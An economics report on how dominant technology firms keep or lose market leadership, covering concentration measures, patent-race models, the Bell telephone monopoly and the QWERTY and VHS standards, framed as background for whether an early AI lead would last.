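# How dominant technology firms keep or lose their lead, and what this says about an early lead in AI

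## What market leadership is, and what keeps or ends it

The market leader is the firm with the largest share of sales or users in a defined market. Some technology firms have held that position for decades, and others have lost it within a few years of a new product's arrival. The first question for this report is whether a firm that gets ahead in a technology usually stays ahead. The second is whether an AI system that got ahead of all the others, or the developer or country in control of it, would also stay ahead. In the most extreme case, the AI leader would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. The report starts with firms mainly because business history offers more than a century of material on the first question, and nothing comparable exists for the second.

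### Measuring a lead

Whether a firm is the leader depends on how the market is defined. A bakery with the most customers in its village leads the village market but has a tiny share of the national one. Within a given market, persistence of leadership is how long the same firm stays the leader, and turnover is the replacement of one leader by another.

Concentration is something else: how much of a market's sales go to its few largest firms. The older measure, as the textbook chapter OpenStax's *Corporate Mergers* explains, is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the top firms, typically the top four to eight. The more common one now is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms. The example in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* is a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

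30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is 10,000, its maximum, when one firm has the whole market, and 1,000 when ten firms have equal shares, as in the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000). American competition authorities generally treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Because the index squares market shares, it gives large firms extra weight. Four firms with 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent of a market have the same four-firm concentration ratio, 100 percent, as the four firms in the Department's example, but their index is 5,200, twice as high.

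A concentration index can stay high while the market leader changes. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, and the largest and smallest swap shares over five years, the index is 3,000 at both the start and the end, even though the market has a new leader. Evidence that an industry has become more concentrated therefore does not by itself show that its leaders last longer.

### What protects a leader

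A firm has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as it produces more. Suppose a local newspaper spends $10,000 an issue on reporting and layout and 50 cents a copy on paper and ink. Each copy costs $1.50 if it prints 10,000 and 60 cents if it prints 100,000. A newcomer with a tenth of the larger paper's readers therefore needs 2.5 times as much revenue per copy to break even. Size also raises the return on research, because a large firm can apply an improved process to a larger volume of production, as Shapiro (2012) points out in *Competition and Innovation*. An improvement that saves a cent per copy is worth $1,000 an issue to the larger paper and $100 to the newcomer.

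A learning curve is a fall in unit cost as a firm's total past output grows, much as the sixth identical flat-pack chair takes less time to assemble than the first. A challenger with enough money can match the leader's scale by building an equally large plant, but it cannot buy ten years of past production. It can, however, hire the people who did the producing. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that staff who move between firms carry knowledge with them, and that any productive use of information reveals at least part of it. How long a learning advantage lasts therefore depends on how quickly rivals acquire what the leader has learned.

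A product has a network effect when it is worth more to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is little use to someone whose friends all use a different one. A better product can therefore lose to a worse one that has more users. Economists call it tipping when one network's lead grows until it takes most of the market, and lock-in when users stay with a standard because switching would be more trouble than it is worth to any one of them. Typewriter keyboards and video recorders are the classic examples, though both are disputed.

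A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time, data or skill by changing supplier. Moving a bank account means giving the new number to an employer, a landlord and every company that collects a monthly payment, and many people put up with a mediocre bank to avoid it. Switching costs help the leader, but they can also discourage innovation. Shapiro argues that where high switching costs keep market shares stable, a firm that offers better value can win few sales, so neither the leader nor its challengers gain much by innovating. Such a market may have the same leader for a long time and little improvement in the product.

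All four advantages are tied to a particular product or way of making it. A large film factory is of little use for making digital cameras. When a new technology arrives, the leader's position depends a lot on whether it has a reason to develop or buy the technology before another firm does.

### The incumbent's two incentives

Economic theory gives two opposing answers. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of this literature, traces the debate to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, whose work can be read as supporting either side. He thought large firms were a more stable base for research, but he also described a process of "creative destruction" in which monopolies are temporary. Gilbert defines the incentive to innovate as a firm's profit if it invests in research minus its profit if it does not, and the two sides disagree only about what determines the second profit.

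Suppose a monopoly earns 100 a year. If a newcomer entered with a competing product, price competition would reduce the total to 70, and each firm would earn 35. Keeping the newcomer out is therefore worth 100 − 35 = 65 to the incumbent, while getting in is worth 35 to the newcomer, which currently earns nothing. If entry depends on a single thing that both can bid for, such as a patent, the incumbent can win by offering 36. It would still have 64 left, compared with 35 if it lost.

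This is the preemption incentive, which Richard Gilbert and David Newbery set out in 1982 in "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly". In their model, the incumbent outbids the newcomer whenever one monopolist earns more than two rivals would earn between them. As Norbäck and colleagues (2020) recall, the incumbent may even develop a "sleeping" patent, which it uses only to keep others out.

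The arithmetic is hard to fault, but the argument holds only under several conditions, which Gilbert lists. The highest spender must be nearly certain to win the patent, and there must be no other way into the market. The second condition matters a lot, because if three newcomers each have a separate route in, and each route is worth 35 to its owner, the incumbent has to pay at least 105 to close them all, which is more than the monopoly earns.

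Another condition is that a newcomer who wins the patent cannot make a deal with the incumbent, a point for which Gilbert cites the economist Stephen Salant. If the two firms competed, they would earn 35 each, or 70 in total, while a monopoly would earn 100. If the newcomer can sell the patent to the incumbent, the sale therefore creates 30 to share, and an even split leaves each firm with 50. Winning the patent at the outset is then worth 50 to the newcomer and 100 − 50 = 50 to the incumbent, so the incumbent no longer has an advantage in the bidding. The monopoly survives because the incumbent ends up with the patent either way, but the newcomer has a much stronger incentive to do the research.

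If a new product would earn its sole owner 120 and make the old one worthless, an incumbent that already earns 100 and faces no threat of entry would gain only 20 from it. A newcomer would gain the full 120, so if the research costs 50, it is worthwhile only for the newcomer. Arrow made this argument in 1962, writing that "preinvention monopoly power acts as a strong disincentive to further innovation". The economist Jean Tirole later named it the replacement effect, because the incumbent's new product displaces sales of its old one.

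Arrow's conclusion does not always extend to new products. His model concerns a cheaper process for making an existing good, and a firm that has the new process no longer needs the old one. A new product, however, may leave the old one worth selling. Gilbert describes models in which a monopolist sells the old and new versions side by side, to customers willing to pay different amounts, and gains more from the invention than a newcomer would. Arrow's conclusion does hold for products when the new one makes the old one obsolete, as in the example above.

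Arrow also defined monopoly narrowly, as a market in which only the monopolist could invent. He considered a firm with a temporary lead, whose market others could enter with their own inventions, closer to competition. Few technology companies have been monopolists in his sense. The threat of entry also changes the incumbent's incentive to invent. If a newcomer is certain to bring out the new product when the incumbent doesn't, then without the invention the incumbent earns zero instead of 100. The invention is therefore worth 120 to the incumbent, the same as to the newcomer.

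Real firms are somewhere between those two situations, because nobody knows whose research will succeed. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1982; journal version 1983) builds this uncertainty into the model. More spending raises a firm's chance of making the discovery in any given period but doesn't guarantee it. The numbers above roughly illustrate the effect. If the incumbent puts the newcomer's chance of success at 30 percent, having the invention is worth 120 to the incumbent in three cases out of ten and 20 in the other seven, or 50 on average, while the newcomer still stands to gain 120. Reinganum found that the incumbent invests less than the newcomer and so wins the patent less than half the time. She concluded that lasting monopoly was much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggested.

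According to Gilbert, her result holds when the invention is "drastic", meaning that competition from the old technology does not limit what the inventor can earn, and for some inventions that are less than drastic. When the old product remains a close substitute, as in the example with 35 each, their preemption result can still hold under uncertainty. Gilbert reports plausible numerical examples in which the incumbent spends more than twice as much as the entrant.

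Together, the models predict that market leaders will be good at fending off rivals who improve on the leaders' existing products, but vulnerable to new products that make those worthless, especially when the leaders think the threat is remote. This prediction can be tested against history. The models assume that managers see the numbers and act on them. Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, which he developed from the hard disk drive industry, instead attributes leaders' fall to the attention they give their best customers.

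### Head starts in research

A firm can also lead in research before anyone has a product to sell. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that, under some conditions, even a small head start decides who wins the patent race.

In their first model, two firms race for a patent, and a firm's chance of discovery at any moment rises with the time it has already spent on research. A firm racing alone expects a profit, but both expect a loss if neither gives up. One firm starts slightly earlier and, because neither can speed up, always has more experience. It is therefore the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. From then on it will not quit, so the other firm must. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so the second never enters. This holds however short the head start is,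 even though discovery is partly luck and the second firm would have had a real chance of winning.

A tiny head start is no longer decisive once the follower can overtake the leader. In a second version, the research has two stages, and the firm that is behind may happen to finish the first stage before its rival and become the favorite, so it can be worth competing. In a third version, firms can vary their effort but see each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader reacts. As the delay shrinks toward zero, the tiny head start becomes decisive again, so a leader is in a much stronger position if it can watch its pursuers closely.

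Later work complicates this picture. Gilbert describes 2003 simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's accumulated knowledge keeps producing discoveries without new spending, so the leader can ease off, and the follower often spends more and closes the gap. In another model in his survey, by Boone, the outcome depends on how hard the firms compete. Under aggressive competition the most efficient firm values a further cost reduction most and tends to stay in front, while under weak competition the least efficient firm values it most. None of these models alone shows what a head start is worth, because one first has to know whether overtaking is possible in the technology in question and whether past research keeps producing results without new spending.

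### The choice of cases

The nine cases that follow, from the Bell telephone monopoly to the AI developers of the 2020s, were chosen because they are well documented. This skews the sample toward firms that faced antitrust trials or collapsed, because those events produce court files, memoirs and academic studies. A firm that leads the market for an industrial valve for forty years leaves few records. The cases can show whether scale, learning, networks or switching costs protected a particular firm, and what it did when a replacement for its product appeared. Because the sample is skewed, they can't show how common each outcome is, so after the cases the report turns to counts of how long leaders last across hundreds of industries.

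## The Bell telephone monopoly, 1876 to 1984

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876 and obtained a second basic patent in 1877. The company that grew out of those patents led the American telephone market for about a century, until an antitrust settlement broke it up in 1984. The Bell System, or Bell, eventually had four parts: the parent company, American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), which also ran the long-distance lines; the local operating companies; Western Electric, which made the equipment; and, from 1925, the research arm, Bell Laboratories.

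### The patents, and competition without them

The telegraph company Western Union was an obvious early rival. *Telephomania* (2014) recounts that in 1879 the Boston investors who owned Bell's patents agreed with Western Union to divide the market, with Bell keeping to telephones and Western Union to telegraphs. The patents kept everyone else out. Bell charged high prices and served mainly businesses and wealthy homes in the larger cities, and its managers thought of the telephone as a substitute for the telegraph.

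The two basic patents expired in March 1893 and January 1894. Bell could have cut its prices beforehand to deter entrants, but it mostly didn't. Its managers expected to keep control through their long-distance network and lawsuits over other patents, a belief that *AT&T's Strategic Response to Competition* traces to habits from their early careers. In New York, however, Bell's local company introduced charges per call in 1894 and cut the minimum yearly cost of a line from $240 to $150. Elsewhere, anyone who could buy equipment and string wires could start a telephone company, so there were now too many ways into the market for Bell to deter entry.

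A little over ten years later, the independent companies ran 6,150 exchanges and Bell ran 1,514, according to *The Competitive Years*. Many were small, but *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies* (Gabel and Weiman, 1998) reports that the independents had almost half of all American telephones by 1907. Bell's average charge for local service fell from over $70 a year in 1894 to about $31 in 1910. The number of telephones per thousand people grew by 23.7 percent a year between 1894 and 1907, compared with 9.7 percent in the last decade of Bell's patents. The independents also adopted the handset and the automatic switch, which improved service and lowered operating costs.

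Gabel and Weiman's figures for the average minimum yearly rates show how far the competition reached:

| | Business | Residential |
|---|---|---|
| Bell in 1894, before entry | $68.10 | $56.00 |
| Bell in 1909, markets with no rival | $36.00 | $23.75 |
| Bell in 1909, markets with a rival | $41.25 | $22.80 |
| Independents in 1909, markets with a rival | $37.15 | $23.25 |

Bell cut its rates by about half even where it had no rival, presumably because one could have entered at any time. Its costs also fell, but almost half of that drop came from the operating companies paying their own parent company less rent for equipment.

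### Why refusing to connect was not enough

Between 1894 and 1907, the market shifted from Bell toward the independent telephone companies, even though Bell was larger and refused to connect its lines to those of nearby independents. Because a customer of one company could not call a customer of the other, the network effect should have favored Bell and might have tipped the market to it.

Independent telephone companies could compete with Bell partly because most subscribers called few people. Edward Hall, a Bell manager, reported in 1892 that the median subscriber in Buffalo called fewer than 30 different numbers in a month, or 1.6 percent of those on the exchange. Only 7.8 percent called 100 or more. A family that used the telephone to reach the grocer, the doctor and a few relatives lost little by joining a small network, provided those people had joined it too. Independents could therefore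 build a network one neighborhood at a time, with cheap residential service, and for some years they themselves opposed compulsory connection.

Businesses that needed to reach everybody paid for two telephones. In large cities, 15 to 20 percent of subscribers did so. In one city, almost all the large wholesale firms had two telephones, compared with under 15 percent of neighborhood shops and homes. The cost of the second telephone therefore fell mostly on the biggest customers, who also made the most long-distance calls and had the most influence with city governments.

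### Recovery, 1907 to 1921

Theodore Vail returned to run AT&T in 1907 and promoted a single integrated network, which he called "universal" service. Bell now offered to connect independent telephone companies that signed a "sublicense". These companies could exchange long-distance calls with Bell, but they had to stay within a small territory and could not connect to any other long-distance network. Bell also pushed them to raise their prices. Hall worried that cheap independent service would "educate the public in the belief that such low rates must be paying rates".

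Bell made no such offers in the largest cities, because any rival national network would have needed those cities. In 1907 officials and courts in New York, Chicago, Boston and Milwaukee imposed conditions that delayed the independents' entry. Two years later AT&T cut its long-distance rates until the owners of the United States Telephone Company, Bell's most serious long-distance challenger, agreed to sell. The company connected independent exchanges across Ohio and Indiana. The independents had tied their networks together with exclusive contracts, but these were expensive to enforce, and a company that sold out to Bell could often disconnect from the others without penalty.

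Bell's own share of telephones recovered to 55 percent by 1914. With sublicensed companies included, the Bell System's share rose from 63 percent in 1907 to 85 percent in 1914. Gabel, in *Competition in a Network Industry* (published online in 2009), calls Bell's response to its challengers predatory and argues that it worked because government regulation and imperfect capital markets helped Bell.

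The purchases led to a federal antitrust suit. To settle it, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the Attorney General on December 19, 1913, making promises that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its stake of roughly 30 percent in Western Union, which it had bought in 1909, and let independent exchanges use its long-distance lines. It also promised to stop buying competing telephone companies, though Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* says it promised to stop only when the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated interstate telephone service since 1910, objected. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), President Wilson praised AT&T for volunteering "to adjust the business to the conditions of competition".

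The restriction on purchases soon weakened. According to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*, the Attorney General decided in 1914 that the commitment allowed competing local exchanges to merge, even if Bell owned one of them. From 1917 AT&T could buy competitors if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. *Era of Competition (1893–1921)*, by Sterling, Bernt and Weiss, dates the end of local competition to about 1921, when Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act. The act exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Commission approved them.

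### Was it a natural monopoly?

Vail's defenders said that the telephone was a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, and that regulators merely accepted this. Free-market institutes have long argued the reverse. Mises Wire holds that the state created the monopoly through patents, and Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* argues that the rules on connection strengthened AT&T's control. A statement from the FCC, the federal communications regulator, on the centenary of the Kingsbury Commitment similarly describes the commitment as a milestone in AT&T's plan to dominate the market.

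Most of Bell's recovery came before the Kingsbury Commitment, which counts against the strongest version of the second view. The agreement may have helped preserve Bell's position, but it can't have restored it. City governments and courts did help Bell earlier by obstructing its rivals in the places that mattered most.

The natural monopoly argument has a different weakness, which is that local service did not have economies of scale when human operators connected calls. Each extra subscriber made an exchange more expensive to run per telephone, because the number of possible connections grew so quickly. The case for a single network rested on the convenience of reaching everyone, and two companies can provide that if they connect their lines.

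A 1911 Wisconsin law let the state's Railroad Commission order telephone companies to connect their networks. In La Crosse, the commission required Bell and the local independent company to connect for long-distance calls from about November 1914. Bell had argued that customers would leave once they could make long-distance calls from either network. Its share of subscribers in the city fell from 38 percent in 1910 to 18 percent in 1914 and 9 percent in 1918, and then it sold out to the independent. Gabel and Weiman conclude that connection fatally weakened Bell there, although most of that decline came before the networks were connected. In Janesville, where the commission ordered connection for local calls as well, neither company's competitive position suffered.

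La Crosse is some evidence for both sides. Connecting the networks removed Bell's main advantage, but the city still ended up with one telephone company. Gabel and Weiman doubt that connection promoted competition in the long run. Companies had fought for every household when their networks were separate, but they had less reason to once their customers could all call each other, and many agreements divided the territory. It seems that customers wanted one connected network, and perhaps one company in each town, but that neither required a single national owner that also made the equipment.

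### The 1956 decree

By the mid-1950s Bell controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones, and Western Electric made more than 90 percent of telecommunications equipment. Under the Communications Act of 1934, regulators limited Bell's profits to a set return on its investment, but they had much less control over which suppliers it used.

In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied for Bell, and in 1956 the government and AT&T settled with a consent decree that left the company whole. The decree required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge, except to three large firms that already exchanged patents with it, and barred Bell from any business outside telecommunications.

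Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree to test whether a dominant firm's patents hold back other inventors. The decree freed 7,820 patents, of which 58 percent were mainly useful in industries where Bell did not compete. The economists counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, since new patents must cite the earlier ones they build on. To estimate what would have happened without the decree, they matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 of other companies' patents that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations.

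The two groups received similar numbers of citations from 1949 to 1954. Bell's patents began to receive more in 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known. Over the next six years, a Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 percent more than the estimated 0.115 without the decree. Citations from young, small firms and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, and those from everyone else by about 6 percent. Citations from the three excluded firms and a fourth, which already had its own arrangement with Bell, did not increase. This makes it less likely that Bell's technologies had simply become more popular.

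In telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about, the economists found no increase in citations. A rival could now make a telephone to Bell's design, but Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report the same pattern in the journal version of the paper. The 17 percent increase amounts to only about a thousand extra citations, and citations are a rough measure of innovation. The contrast between industries is more informative, because it suggests that by the 1950s Bell's control of the telephone lines protected its equipment business far better than its patents did.

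The antitrust suit affected Bell's behavior even before the decree. Bell's scientists had invented the transistor in 1947, and in 1952 Bell began to license its transistor patents to any company for an advance of $25,000. It also taught the licensees how to make the device. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) finds that follow-on inventions jumped afterwards. Historians cited in the paper think that Bell's managers avoided high prices during the suit so as not to draw attention to their market power, though some of Bell's engineers also hoped to learn from the licensees.

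### Entry at the edges

After the war, nobody tried to build a second national telephone network. The new challengers wanted to attach something to Bell's network, which let them benefit from its network effect instead of having to overcome it.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. AT&T prohibited it, along with every other attachment it had not supplied, and the FCC sided with AT&T. In 1956 a federal appeals court ruled in *Hush-A-Phone v. United States* that customers could use their telephones in ways that benefited them and did no harm to the public. In a broader ruling in 1968, the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on the Carterfone, which linked a two-way radio to a telephone call, and allowed customers to attach any device that did not harm the network. AT&T responded by requiring other companies' equipment to connect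 to its lines through a protective coupler that AT&T supplied.

Long-distance service opened in a similar way. Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI) applied in 1963 to carry private business calls between Chicago and St. Louis by microwave radio, which needs a chain of towers rather than a continuous cable. The FCC approved the plan in 1969 and, in 1971, made Bell connect MCI to its network. Microwave had made it much easier for a newcomer to build the link between cities, but MCI still needed Bell's local wires to reach its customers, so its towers would have been of little use without a right to connect.

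Complaints about how Bell treated these companies led the Department of Justice to sue again in 1974. At the time Bell had about 85 percent of both local and long-distance service and 82 percent of the equipment market. According to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022), the suit accused Bell of refusing to connect rival long-distance carriers and rival equipment, and of steering its operating companies' purchases to Western Electric. Regulation may have added to Bell's incentive to do this. Because profits on local service were capped, Bell could earn more by using its local lines to favor its less tightly regulated businesses.

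The Department of Defense again asked for leniency, but this time the official in charge of the case, William Baxter, resisted. The trial began in 1981, and AT&T settled in January 1982. It agreed to give up its local operating companies, which became seven independent regional firms on January 1, 1984. The new firms had to offer every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines, and they could not manufacture equipment.

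The separated companies soon began to buy equipment from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that American patenting in the technologies where Bell had been active rose by 19 percent relative to similar fields, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 percent, but the number of its most important patents did not fall. Patent counts can rise because firms file more readily, but research spending in the industry also increased after the break-up, which suggests that innovation rose too. In 1956, rivals had gained access to Bell's inventions but not to its customers, and telecommunications innovation had barely increased.

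Bell had great advantages in size, research and network, but it lost almost half the market between 1894 and 1907, when it relied on them most. It recovered partly through purchases and price cuts, and partly with help from city governments and courts. Its monopoly then lasted because Congress, regulators and the military accepted a single national telephone company. New technology gave MCI a cheaper way to carry calls, but the monopoly ended only when the government stopped letting Bell decide who could connect to its lines.

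## How typewriter keyboards and video recorders became standards

Between 1894 and 1907 Bell lost market share to much smaller telephone networks, because most subscribers called only a few people. A lead is much harder to reverse when every buyer benefits from each additional user of the same product. The usual examples are the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video cassette. Economists broadly agree that both markets settled on one standard, but they still argue over whether either standard was worse than its rival.

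### How a market tips

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who set it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the paper, it went through six years and 14 rewrites. The journal version is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each buys one of the two and keeps it. Half of them lean toward A and half toward B, but both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. Arthur uses letters for the amounts, so the numbers here are only an illustration:

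| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who leans toward A | $20, plus $2 per earlier buyer of A | $11, plus $2 per earlier buyer of B |
| Buyer who leans toward B | $10, plus $2 per earlier buyer of A | $15, plus $2 per earlier buyer of B |

At first, all buyers follow their own preference, so the lead moves back and forth as if by coin tosses. Once A is three buyers ahead, its lead is worth $6 to each buyer, more than the $5 by which B's natural customers prefer B. From then on, everyone buys A. B can win in the same way, but it must get five buyers ahead, because A's natural customers prefer A by $9.

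Suppose the third buyer leans toward A and the other six of the first seven lean toward B, so that B has six users and A has one. The next buyer who leans toward A would get $22 from A and $23 from B, so they buy B. A subsidy of slightly more than $1 would still be enough to make that buyer choose A, but after another hundred sales of B, the subsidy would have to be more than $201.

With equal numbers of users, A is worth $15 to the average buyer and B only $13, so buyers would do better on average if everyone used A. But B takes the market three times in eight, which is the chance of getting five ahead before falling three behind in a series of fair coin tosses. On average the market tips after only 15 buyers, and even someone who knew every number in the table could not predict which way it would go. Economists call such an outcome path dependent, meaning that early and possibly accidental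 events affect where the market ends up.

The worse technology can also win without luck. Suppose all buyers are alike, and technology A is worth $10 plus $1 for each person already using it, while technology B is worth $8 plus $3 for each person already using it. The first buyer chooses A. For the second buyer, A is worth $11 and B is still worth $8, so that buyer also chooses A, as does everyone afterwards. If they had all chosen B, every buyer from the third onward would have been better off, but no buyer would have gained by being the first to choose it.

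Arthur's result depends on the gains from adoption continuing. If they level off, he notes, both technologies can survive. Nobody in his model owns A or B, so no firm can cut its price to win early buyers. His buyers also look only at past sales, whereas someone buying a telephone or a video recorder cares how many people will join later. When buyers look ahead, a product can win merely because people expect it to. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied this situation in work from 1983 onward. Their 1985 article is one of the usual references for network effects, which *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, calls network externalities.

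### David's account of QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) applies this reasoning to typewriters. Christopher Latham Sholes filed for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars swung up to hit the paper from below, and they jammed if the typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys until the bars jammed less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but the machine sold poorly at $125 during an economic slump. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s.

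Competitors soon built machines that avoided the jamming altogether, for example by putting the type on a rotating sleeve. Some of these machines used a keyboard called the "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that could spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists first learned on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typewriter was worth little to an office without someone who could use its layout. As offices bought more QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn made the machines more useful to offices. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the skill to another job. But manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they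 adapted to the typists.

He concluded that competition had led to "standardization on the wrong system". As evidence, he cited the U.S. Navy's experience with a layout that W. L. Dealey and August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented in the 1930s. The Navy reported during the Second World War that typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

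### The case against the Dvorak keyboard

*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argued that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". They summarized the evidence in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in the magazine Reason. They had searched several national libraries for the Navy report before finding a copy held by a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont.

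The Navy retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen 75 percent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. The Navy gave 18 other typists further training on QWERTY, and they improved by 28 percent from 29 words a minute. But it measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. An average of four early tests already includes some of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that using this average as the starting speed was alone enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The Navy's report also didn't explain how the Navy chose the typists for either group. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard,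 ran the experiment himself.

Strong ran his own test for the General Services Administration, which supplies federal offices, and published it in 1956. Ten government typists training four hours a day needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who practiced on their usual keyboard and improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

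Strong's result is less damaging to David than it looks, because David's theory also predicts that people who already know one layout will find it too expensive to change. The second phase is harder for David to explain, though the Dvorak group had already practiced for more than a hundred hours and may have made the easiest gains. Finding out which layout is better to learn would require teaching beginners on each. Dvorak had tried this, but he compared pupils of different ages, in different schools, who took different tests. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis, in turn, of disclosing only selected facts about Strong.

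Later trials found only small differences. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster on the Dvorak keyboard after 104 hours of training, while a 1978 study at Oregon State University found that typists had reached at most 97.6 percent of their old QWERTY speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a comparison group extra training on QWERTY. If the 2.6 percent gain is accurate, a typist would need about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time typing, to make up the 104 hours spent training. That is long enough to keep an experienced typist on QWERTY, but the economy as a whole would lose little from typists staying with it.

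Liebowitz and Margolis also questioned how far QWERTY's victory was an accident. They found newspaper reports of many typing contests, whereas the popular story credits the victory to a single one in 1888. Its winner, Frank McGurrin, was supposedly the only touch typist alive and happened to use a Remington. McGurrin won another contest in New York with 95.8 words a minute, but the runner-up typed 95.2. Thomas Osborne reached 126 in Toronto on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. QWERTY therefore had serious competition at a time when most offices buying typewriters had no typists yet. This doesn't show that it won on merit, because chance could have decided between several layouts that were about equally fast, but in that case the choice would not have mattered much.

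### The replies

David answered his critics in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). Path dependence, he argued, requires only that several stable outcomes were possible and that events unrelated to their overall efficiency determined which one occurred. The result may be perfectly good. He also objected that the argument that a better keyboard would already have replaced QWERTY was circular, because it assumed that markets correct such mistakes. In his view, there is no reason in economic theory to expect the best product to win when there are network effects, so anyone who claims that it did must provide the evidence.

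He is right about the definition, though it gives up much of what made the 1985 article famous. His argument about the burden of proof is less convincing. Network effects mean we can't presume that the market chose well, but they don't justify presuming that it chose badly. If neither side has a good comparison of the keyboards, it is reasonable to conclude that nobody knows which is better and that the difference is probably small.

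In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that Sholes arranged the keys so that neighboring typebars carried letters that rarely occur together in English. They examined about 600 letters and other papers of Sholes's business partner and studied the typewriter's mechanism. In the early machines the typebars hung in a ring, and two neighboring bars were likely to jam if the typist used them one after the other. With 26 letters and only 42 to 44 bars, some letters had to be neighbors. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would use neighboring bars in succession 146 times with the QWERTY arrangement and 2,358 times with the Dvorak arrangement, about 16 times as often.

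QWERTY was therefore much the better of the two layouts on the machines of the 1870s. In the letters, Sholes and his partners worry constantly about speed, which is hard to reconcile with the widespread belief that he designed QWERTY to slow typists down. Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY should not be the textbook example of an inferior standard. But Kay's earlier study, *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), found strong support for the view that QWERTY was path dependent.

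The two findings are compatible. Typewriters with a different mechanism took over in the early twentieth century, and computers have no typebars, so the original reason for the layout disappeared but the layout stayed. Arthur had described this in 1983 as the most common form of lock-in, in which people adopt a technology for good reasons and cannot easily leave it when conditions change. It is still disputed whether any other layout is so much better that keeping this one is a real loss.

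### VHS and Betamax

Sony introduced its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and its Japanese rival JVC followed with VHS in 1976. Neither machine could play the other's cassettes. The first Betamax cassettes held one hour of video, while the first VHS cassettes held two, enough for most films. JVC also shared its format widely, most importantly with Matsushita, a very large Japanese consumer electronics company that could make recorders in huge numbers. VHS overtook Betamax in annual sales in 1978, and its lead kept growing. Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988.

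Film rental probably widened a lead that VHS had already gained through longer recordings and more manufacturers. A rental shop with limited shelf space does best to stock the format that most of its customers own, which gives the next buyer a reason to choose that format too. Rental became a big business only in the early 1980s, after VHS had moved ahead.

Many people believe that VHS beat Betamax despite being the worse product. IIASA's account calls Beta "technologically better", and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, lists VHS and QWERTY as inferior technologies that became locked in. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that VHS recorded for longer and that many buyers preferred it. They also point out that Betamax came first, so the VHS win is an odd example of a head start deciding the outcome.

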